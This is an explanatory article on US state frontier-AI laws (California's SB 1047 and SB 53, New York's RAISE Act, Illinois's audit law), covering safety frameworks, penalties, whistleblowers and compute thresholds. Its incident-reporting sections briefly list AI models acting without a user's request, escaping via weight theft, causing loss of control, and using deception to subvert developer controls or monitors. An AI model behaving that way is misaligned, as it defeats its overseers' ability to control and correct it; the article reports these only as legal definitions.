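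Developers also had to report a safety incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had happened. The bill listed four kinds of incident: a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of the controls on it, and unauthorised use to cause critical harm. An incident counted only if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, but it did not need to have caused any harm. The bill also prohibited retaliation against employees who told the state about violations or unreasonable risks.

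### Why following the protocol was not enough

Reasonable care is an old standard from negligence law, which asks whether someone took the precautions a sensible person would have taken in the same position. SB 1047 applied it throughout the life of a model. Besides following its protocol, a developer had to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards before release and any other measures needed to prevent unreasonable risks. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. This ban applied regardless of what the protocol allowed, and it covered much internal use.

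To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks. Under the bill, these factors would all have been "relevant but not conclusive".

Suppose Larkfield's protocol allowed 50 of 1,000 harmful requests to get a useful answer, and Larkfield released its model after the first test, when 30 did. It would have followed its protocol, but a court could still have found that it took too little care, particularly if other developers of comparable models allowed only 10. If Larkfield had instead set its limit at 10 and released the model when 12 requests got useful answers, it would have violated the separate duty to carry out its protocol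 as written. It might still have persuaded a court that it had taken reasonable care overall.

The bill would also have required developers to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the federal US AI Safety Institute and California's Government Operations Agency, which would have issued guidance every year from 2027. Developers would not have had to follow the guidance, but one that ignored it would presumably have had to explain why if something went wrong. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement assessing, among other things, the risk that the protocol might be insufficient even if the company complied with it.

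This combination would have reduced the incentive to promise little, because a weak protocol would have counted against the developer in court. The comparison with other developers would have been less useful if the whole industry had low standards, because a protocol could match the others and still be inadequate. A court could then have relied on the other considerations and on the ban on unreasonable risk.

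The Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, that meant up to $20 million and then up to $60 million, compared with SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation. But these penalties applied only if the violation caused death, injury, damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that merely published its protocol late would not have risked them. The Attorney General could also seek damages, and could ask a court to order a developer to comply with any part of the law before anyone was harmed.

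### Arguments over the bill

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) began its analysis of an earlier draft with a statement by current and former employees of AI companies, who warned of dangers from AI as extreme as human extinction.

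Anthropic's position is the best documented. In a letter to Newsom dated 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described safety and security protocols as "flexible policies for managing catastrophic risk" and judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although it was not certain. It estimated that the legislature's amendments went about halfway toward the changes it had requested in July. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it already had a protocol and some of its competitors did not, but its letter also described the bill's problems in some detail.

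Much of the disagreement was about how clear the duties were. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, OpenAI argued that the bill created an uncertain legal environment and that AI regulation belonged to the federal government. Anthropic worried that auditors would have to check compliance with every requirement in the bill, including the open-ended duty of reasonable care, and that this might distract them from the parts that mattered most for safety. Courts also apply the reasonable care standard in ordinary negligence cases, where they can usually draw on earlier cases and settled professional practice. Only four AI companies had published a protocol by September 2024, so at first a court would have had little to compare a developer's protocol with.

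But the voluntary system was also vague and lacked accountability. Anthropic complained that some companies had no protocol, that others had been vague about theirs, and that nothing prevented a company from making misleading statements about its protocol or its test results. It thought that requiring companies to adopt a protocol and be honest about it would be a major improvement "with very little downside".

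Anthropic, however, thought that publishing a protocol was not enough, because a company could publish very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. Under SB 1047, a developer's liability for a foreseeable catastrophe would have depended partly on the quality of its protocol, which would have given the developer a reason to write one that worked. Anthropic preferred this to detailed rules because it thought companies were better placed than most others to work out which precautions were effective.

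Anthropic was more wary of enforcement before any harm had occurred. An earlier version of the bill would have created a Frontier Model Division with the power to issue prescriptive guidance, which Anthropic considered too rigid for such a young field. In August the legislature removed the division and narrowed enforcement before harm, but kept the Attorney General's power to seek court orders. Anthropic still saw some potential for overreach in that power. But liability after the event is a poor remedy for a catastrophe, because the victims are already dead and the damage may exceed what the company can pay. A regulator that waits for harm can deter a careless developer only if the developer takes a remote possibility seriously.

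People also disagreed about whether the bill was flexible enough. Anthropic argued that methods for reducing catastrophic risk still resembled research problems more than established practice, so the law should require a safety process without dictating its contents. It thought more prescriptive rules, like those for aircraft and cars, might make sense in as little as two or three years. Many opponents thought even the amended bill went too far too soon. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, said the requirements were premature and duplicated federal work. US House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the August amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but still saw substantial problems in the bill's basic design. Meta warned that the bill could make California an unfavourable place to develop AI.

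The bill's other provisions also drew objections. It required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and created a new state board. Anthropic's remaining complaints included the rules for cloud companies, the short deadline for reporting incidents and overly broad protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic thought the burdens were manageable, but that the bill's supporters had realized too late how much opposition unnecessary burdens would provoke.

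### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill did not account for whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. In his view, it applied stringent standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large system.

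The point about small models is serious, but it was an argument for covering more models, which was hard to reconcile with his complaint that the bill was too strict with the large ones. In his complaint about basic functions, he also overlooked that a general-purpose model that drafts emails for one customer may be able to help another with a pathogen. A law about catastrophic misuse therefore has to cover everything the model can do, including things its developer never meant to sell.

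Newsom's other main argument was that rules for such a young technology must be adaptable and based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities are developing. SB 1047 did allow for change, since it would have required developers to review their protocols every year and let the state update the computing threshold. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that it mostly required developers to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. This describes the protocol requirement fairly, but it omits the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, which would have bound developers whatever their policies contained.

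Business groups welcomed the decision. CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, argued that the bill would have stifled innovation, though it also called regulation to promote AI safety "critical". Newsom did not reject compulsory protocols. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences, and that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. In his message, he did not criticize the requirement to write and follow a protocol, or mention audits, liability or reasonable care. He then convened a group of experts, and Wiener used their recommendations in 2025 for a new bill, SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as narrower and focused on transparency.

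## California's SB 53: the duty to write, publish and follow a protocol, 2025

A group of experts that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. They did not endorse a particular bill, but Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to follow the safety rules they publish, but lets them decide nearly all of what those rules say.

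### Trust but verify

The experts called their approach "trust but verify", which GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains as a division of labour. Developers have much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims.

The experts argued for disclosure by citing the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer. Their example for verification was the energy industry, whose own simulations had predicted serious and possibly irreversible harm. They argued that independent assessment could have given policymakers solid evidence much earlier. They also warned that disclosure reveals only what a developer knows, and that developers alone don't fully understand the risks of such a new technology. Outside evaluators are more numerous and varied than a company's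 staff, and they don't depend on the company for their income.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up this argument in *SB 53*, its July 2025 analysis of the bill. The committee compared a developer that assesses itself to a student who grades his own exam, and added compulsory audits to the bill. The audits were removed by the end of the summer, so the final law relies much more on trust than on verification.

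### From "protocol" to "framework"

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025 Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was adding disclosure duties for the largest AI companies. At that stage the bill required a "safety and security protocol". In September the legislature renamed this a "frontier AI framework" but kept the definition, "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The new name had no effect by itself, but the legislature also made important changes to the duties that accompanied the protocol.

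| Provision | July 2025 version | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Describe each matter "in specific detail" | Describe how the developer "approaches" each matter |
| Duty to follow the document | "Write, implement" and publish | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Risk from internal use | Publish the assessments | Send confidential summaries to the state |
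| Revenue that brings a developer under the full duties | Over $100 million | Over $500 million |
| Models | A covered developer's foundation models | Only models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Theft of model weights | Always a reportable incident | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
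| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in a second analysis, in September, that these amendments answered the concerns of the bill's opponents. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Both accounts can be true, because the trade associations that opposed the bill had asked for several of the changes.

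The legislature relaxed what a developer has to write, but one amendment made it clearer that the developer must do what it has written. The July text required a developer to "implement" its protocol, which might have meant only putting it into operation. The enacted text adds "comply with", and the penalty clause lists a developer's failure to comply with its own framework as a violation.

The loss of the audit requirement mattered more than its 2030 start date suggests. Auditors would have reported whether a developer had substantially complied with its protocol and identified any passages too unclear for them to judge compliance. This was the provision aimed most directly at vague promises, and nothing in the final law replaces it.

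### The ten matters

Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code contains the main duties. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer approaches:

1. incorporating national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices
2. defining and assessing the thresholds that indicate whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk
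3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures
7. securing unreleased model weights against theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
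9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

The list covers most of what a good protocol would contain but sets no minimum for any item. The committee's September analysis describes the duty as explaining "whether and how" a developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. On that reading, a company that never hires outside evaluators could satisfy the fifth item by saying so. The second item is harder to avoid because its wording implies that the developer has thresholds, but the developer still chooses how high to set them and whether to express them in numbers.

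The Attorney General can penalise a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". This power probably covers a developer whose framework omits one of the ten matters, but is much less likely to cover one whose framework mentions all ten and promises very little about any of them.

All ten matters concern catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic only if the harm would exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage and would result from a kind of conduct listed in the definition. If a bridge collapsed and killed 60 people because engineers had relied on a model's faulty calculations, the risk would not qualify, because the definition does not list that conduct. Theft by an unsupervised model is listed, but a theft of $5 million would be too small.

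The conduct test is narrower than it was in July. The earlier text covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", whereas the enacted text covers only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. An attack that does $2 billion of damage may therefore fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directs the model. The July version also added up harm across a "scheme, or course of conduct". The final law does not, so four separate thefts of $300 million each would not reach the $1 billion threshold. The legislature widened one part of the definition in the summer by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50.

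### Changing the framework

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law doesn't define "material", and no official has to accept the justification or approve the change. British regulators, by contrast, control important changes to an oil platform's safety case.

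The 30 days allowed for publishing a change also leave it unclear which limit applies before publication. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer with the biology filter, raises its limit on Monday from 10 harmful answers in 1,000 to 40. On Tuesday it releases a model that gives 30, and four weeks later it publishes the new limit. The published limit at the time of release was still 10. Larkfield could argue that it followed the framework then in force and published the change on time. The Attorney General could reply that a developer must comply with the framework it has published, because the same sentence of the law requires it to publish a framework and comply with it. The text does not settle the point, so it would be safer for a company to publish a new limit before releasing a model that relies on it.

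### Reports to the public and the state

SB 53 also requires a transparency report, which describes what a developer did for a particular model, whereas a framework describes what it intends to do. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report need only give a website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may put all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model.

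The law limits a developer's freedom to decide what counts as a release. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Larkfield's early preview for 200 business customers would probably count as deployment, so the transparency report would be due before the preview started. But this definition applies only to the statute, so if Larkfield's own framework has a rule about "release", Larkfield can still define that word there.

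A large frontier developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish the assessments. Business groups still objected to the final version, arguing that a collection of such summaries would interest hackers and foreign governments.

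Frontier developers must also report four kinds of critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering them:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or modification of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

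If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that this is a high threshold for reporting, which spares companies work but may leave governments with less information about future dangers. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would have no duty under SB 53 to report it until somebody was hurt. The office may designate an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule that developers can follow instead.

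### Redactions and false statements

A developer may redact any document it publishes under section 22757.12 as needed to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General demand the unredacted protocol, but SB 53 has no such clause. An official who suspected that a developer had redacted an embarrassing threshold would have to use general investigative powers to see it.

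Frontier developers may not say anything materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risks of their frontier models or how they manage those risks. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are carrying out their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to formal reports, so it seems to cover blog posts and interviews too. It addresses Anthropic's complaint that nothing in the voluntary system stopped a company from misdescribing its own protocol.

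The ban does not cover a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception does not excuse a failure to follow the framework. Suppose Larkfield's testers count 8 harmful answers in 1,000, the company announces that it has met its limit of 10, and a later recount finds 14. If the first count was careful, the announcement was lawful. Larkfield still broke its framework by releasing the model, and its honesty would affect only the size of the penalty.

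### Protection for whistleblowers

Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company has followed its framework, so much depends on employees reporting violations. The California Report had identified a gap in existing law. Most whistleblower protections cover people who report illegal acts, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law. SB 53 closes much of this gap by making compliance with the policy a legal duty.

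The new protections apply to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not silence or punish these employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe that their information shows such a violation or danger. The protections cover reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or an internal investigator, but not to a journalist.

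Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share each quarter's reports with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. In a court case over retaliation, the employee must show that whistleblowing probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can recover legal fees, and a court can order a temporary remedy while the case continues.

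An engineer outside the safety team isn't a covered employee but keeps California's general protection for reporting illegal acts. The September amendments removed contractors, so the new rules don't protect the outside red-teamers and auditors who may see the most problems. A vague framework also weakens the protections. An employee who sees a filter let through 30 harmful answers can report a violation if the framework sets a limit of 10, but only a difference of opinion if it promises "appropriate" filtering.

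### The penalty

A large frontier developer is liable to a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so customers, rivals and campaign groups can complain about a violation but cannot sue for the penalty themselves. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must still publish a basic transparency report and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

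The September cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million affected only repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. The July bill had three tiers, and a first violation of that kind already carried a maximum of $1 million. An innocent paperwork error carried a maximum of $10,000, and the company had 30 days to correct a first error without paying anything. The final law sets the same $1 million maximum for every violation and gives companies no time to correct errors. CalChamber and two technology trade associations objected that a company might pay $1 million for a technical mistake, although a court that follows the law's instruction to consider severity should award far less.

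SB 53 is also stricter than the vetoed SB 1047 in one respect. SB 1047 would have penalized a violation only after it had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Under SB 53, Larkfield could be liable for releasing a model above its own limit even if nobody misused it.

The maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the full duties cover. If fixing a filter would delay a launch by two weeks and cost Larkfield $5 million in profit, paying a single maximum penalty would be cheaper than delaying, even if the violation were certain to be detected. This comparison depends on how courts count violations, because the law does not define "per violation". If a court counted each day of those two weeks as a separate violation, the maximum would be $14 million and delaying would be cheaper.

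### Why the duty may reward vague promises

A developer can reduce its risk of breaking a rule by making its models safer or by promising less. SB 53 penalises broken promises but sets no minimum for what a developer must promise, so any developer can choose the second method.

Suppose Larkfield has a competitor, Pennmoor, with an equally good model and filter. Larkfield promises that no more than 10 of 1,000 harmful requests will get a useful answer, while Pennmoor promises "appropriate" filtering. Each company releases four models a year. The figures below are invented.

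| | Larkfield (precise) | Pennmoor (vague) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a release breaks the promise | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one breach in a year | 34% | 4% |
| Chance that the Attorney General discovers and proves a breach | 50% | 20% |
| Average penalty for a proven breach | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected penalties per year | $120,000 | $4,800 |

The last row multiplies four releases by the chance of a breach, the chance of proof and the average penalty. Larkfield can expect to pay 25 times as much as Pennmoor for the same conduct. But the difference is $115,200 a year, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. If fines were the only consequence, few executives would rewrite a safety policy to avoid them.

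Fines are unlikely to be the only consequence. A company that a court finds has broken its own safety rules could lose customers and staff, and the finding might help people who sue it over some later harm. If a proven breach cost $50 million in such ways, Larkfield's expected loss would be $10 million a year and Pennmoor's $400,000. Vagueness would then be worth $9.6 million a year. A larger fine would also make vagueness more valuable, so raising the penalty without requiring some minimum content would give companies more reason to avoid making promises, as well as to keep the ones they make.

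The duty to follow its own rules gives a developer a reason to make promises that are easy to keep, whether they are vague or precise but lax. Larkfield, for example, could promise a limit of 50 in 1,000, which it would almost always meet and could easily prove it had met. A cautious lawyer may prefer that limit to the word "appropriate", which a judge might one day interpret by looking at what other developers do.

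Several things discourage lax or missing limits, and publication is probably the most important. The California Report predicted a "race to the top", in which customers and critics would notice the companies with weak practices. A lax limit is easy to criticise once it is public, and so is the absence of a limit when competitors have one. In its letter supporting SB 53, quoted in the committee's September analysis, Anthropic made a related argument that without a law, companies would face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. But the California experts expected the race to result from disclosure combined with outside verification, and SB 53 requires only the disclosure.

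The duty to justify changes helps preserve a company's existing promises. If Larkfield wanted to replace its limit of 10 with "appropriate", it would have to publish the change and give an honest reason. This makes weakening a promise embarrassing, but it doesn't fix a framework that was vague from the start.

Transparency reports also reveal some of what a vague framework conceals, because a large developer must summarise its assessment results in them whatever its framework promises. If Pennmoor's filter let through 30 requests in 1,000, an honest summary might show it. But Pennmoor chooses which tests to run and how much to put in the summary, and it can redact trade secrets.

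Ordinary negligence law also still applies, because SB 53 doesn't relieve developers of duties under other laws. The legislature declared that safety would depend partly on developers taking "due care". If a catastrophe led to a lawsuit, a framework that committed Pennmoor to nothing might look like evidence of carelessness. SB 1047 would have required courts to consider the quality of a protocol, but under SB 53 a claimant would have to argue that it is relevant.

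*California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*, from Stanford Law School, judges the law more harshly. It rates SB 53 against ten principles, finds at best partial or vague alignment with each, and concludes that the law provides merely a "disclosure of intentions". Some of the low marks are irrelevant, such as a zero for data stewardship, which has little to do with catastrophe. "Disclosure of intentions" also understates the law, because a developer has a legal duty to carry out the intentions it discloses in its framework. But the phrase does describe a framework like Pennmoor's, whose stated intentions are too general for anyone to enforce.

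A legal minimum would address the problem more directly than a larger fine. In November 2026, the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory standards (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

### Which models the law covers

Both thresholds for the full duties, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, drew criticism before the law passed. The California Report cautioned against judging developers by general measures of company size, because small firms such as the Chinese company DeepSeek can build influential and risky models. It recommended using computing power, if at all, as a simple first filter for companies that deserve closer attention. SB 53 instead uses it as a cutoff for the full duties.

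In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported outside estimates that only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. They expected the other major developers to cross that threshold soon, but Anthropic has crossed it much less often than they expected. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Kaplan attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

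SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had clarified that the company's figure also includes these later stages. Anthropic and the statute therefore seem to count in much the same way, and most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models in the legal sense. If Anthropic had counted only the original run, its models might still have crossed the legal threshold.

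Because the count is cumulative, updates can turn a model into a frontier model. For example, a hypothetical model with 6 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning totals 9 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. If the developer adds another 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the new version totals 1.1 × 10^26 and is above it. The statute doesn't mention the computing used when a larger model generates training data for a smaller one, which could considerably change some totals.

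Anthropic is a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same LessWrong discussion, guesses that its Mythos and Fable models are above it, that Claude Opus 5.5 probably is too, and that several earlier Opus models are below. If that is right, Anthropic must have a framework, but the framework has to cover only the models above the threshold. For the others, SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report, summaries of internal-use risk or incident reports. A developer that kept every model below 10^26 would have no duties under the law, whatever its revenue.

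A company may voluntarily extend its framework to smaller models, but it is unclear whether the law would then require the company to follow the framework for those models. The penalty clause covers any failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework", which suggests that it would. But the law defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risk, and defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models, which suggests that it would not. The whistleblower rules are broader and refer to foundation models of any size, so a covered employee at a frontier developer can report a catastrophic danger from a model below the threshold.

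Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because smaller models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered. The same objection now applies to SB 53, with better evidence to support it. Kaplan's disclosure concerns only one company, though, and other developers may use more computing power for similar results. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. He also said that the company had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had recommended since June 2026 that regulators lower the figure to 10^25. He expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

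Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Developers usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish said that people outside Anthropic had generally overestimated how much computing power it used. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell anyone how many operations it used. The developer therefore initially decides whether its model is a frontier model, and an official who doubted the answer would have little public information to check it against.

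The July bill would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final law, the California Department of Technology only recommends changes, and the legislature has to pass them. The department must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer could verify that a definition applies. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

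## New York, Illinois and the European Union: other versions of the duty, 2025 to 2026

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI law in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. The New York bill would have required developers to have a protocol and banned them from releasing a model that was too dangerous. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, drops the ban and closely follows SB 53. Illinois used the same template in July 2026 but added a compulsory yearly audit. The European Union (EU) imposes a general duty to assess and reduce risk, and companies can show that they meet it by following a code that requires a protocol.

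### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

The June text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) required a "safety and security protocol" from any developer that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. The protocol had to describe reasonable protections that, if they worked, would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or by a model committing a serious crime without meaningful human intervention. The developer also had to describe its tests in detail and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. It had to publish the protocol, with redactions, and give state officials, on request, a fuller copy that left out only what federal law protected.

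Whatever the protocol said, the developer also had to put appropriate safeguards in place against unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could not deploy a model if doing so would create such a risk. "Deploy" included the developer's own use of the model for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, so the ban would have covered much internal use.

Like New York's bill, California's vetoed SB 1047 banned some releases, so under either bill a developer could have followed its protocol and still released a model unlawfully. But SB 1047's penalties applied only after harm or an imminent threat. Under New York's bill, the Attorney General could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or asked a court to stop the release, even without harm or an imminent threat.

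The bill's protocol requirement was weaker than SB 1047's. The bill required developers to "implement" their protocols but did not expressly require them to comply with those protocols, and it did not require the rules to be objective enough for an outsider to check. Much of the bill's force therefore came from the ban.

Hochul objected that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). The magazine City & State New York (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a proposal nearly identical to California's SB 53, and that the bill was rewritten on that model with a few additions. The rewrite replaces the vague standard of "unreasonable risk" with more specific topics that a developer must cover, but it sets no standard for how safe a model has to be.

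A New York governor can sign a bill after agreeing with legislators that they will later change it through a chapter amendment. Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025. Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repeals the entire original article, including the ban, and postpones the start date to 1 January 2027.

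The June text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after Hochul signed it, so the ban seems to have been formally in force for eight days. It had little chance to affect anyone because the legislature had already voted to remove it.

### What New York added to California's model

The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies SB 53's main definitions almost word for word. It also copies the duty to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework, and the list of ten matters it must cover. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck notes that a framework must describe how a developer "handles" each matter in New York and how it "approaches" each in California, but judges that the difference may have no practical effect.

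Another difference in wording, which may matter more, is that New York requires the developer to describe the ten matters "in detail". California's legislature deleted a similar phrase from SB 53 before passing it. Pennmoor, Larkfield's imaginary competitor, promises only "appropriate" filtering, so it would find it harder to argue in New York than in California that its framework complied.

New York also requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so, while California allows 15 days from discovery. If Larkfield's engineers find logs on Monday morning that give them good reason to think a model has dangerously deceived its monitors, the New York report is due on Thursday morning, even if they are still investigating. Larkfield can amend the report later. As in California,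 it must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, administers the law, and large frontier developers pay the cost. The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the office opened registration for these developers on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to pursue violations.

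From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement of its owners and contacts and paid its share of the costs. This is also a ban, but a developer can avoid it by filing and paying, however dangerous its model is. The penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day.

For more serious violations, including a failure to follow the framework, the Attorney General may seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These limits are a tenth of those in the June text. The final version also omits the express power to seek court orders, although it preserves remedies under other laws. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) points out that the Act lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of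 earlier drafts. The legislature had removed both by June 2025, before Hochul's rewrite.

The new office's power to make rules may turn out to be New York's most important addition. The office can adopt regulations to implement the law, and it may consider further reporting requirements, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks. In California, the legislature must approve even a change to the definitions.

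New York's office could plausibly issue a rule defining "in detail", for example by requiring developers to state numerical limits for their filters. A rule that set those limits would be harder to defend in court, because the law leaves thresholds and safeguards to the developer. Spangler reports that Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Such a requirement would probably need a new law.

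### Illinois's compulsory audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one core template.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" the same ten matters as California's law, but the description need not be "in detail", as New York requires. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency within 72 hours.

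From 1 January 2027, developers must register in Illinois and report incidents there. Illinois law does not require them to write or follow a framework, or to hire an auditor, until a year later.

From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's section on frameworks and transparency. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier AI safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking.

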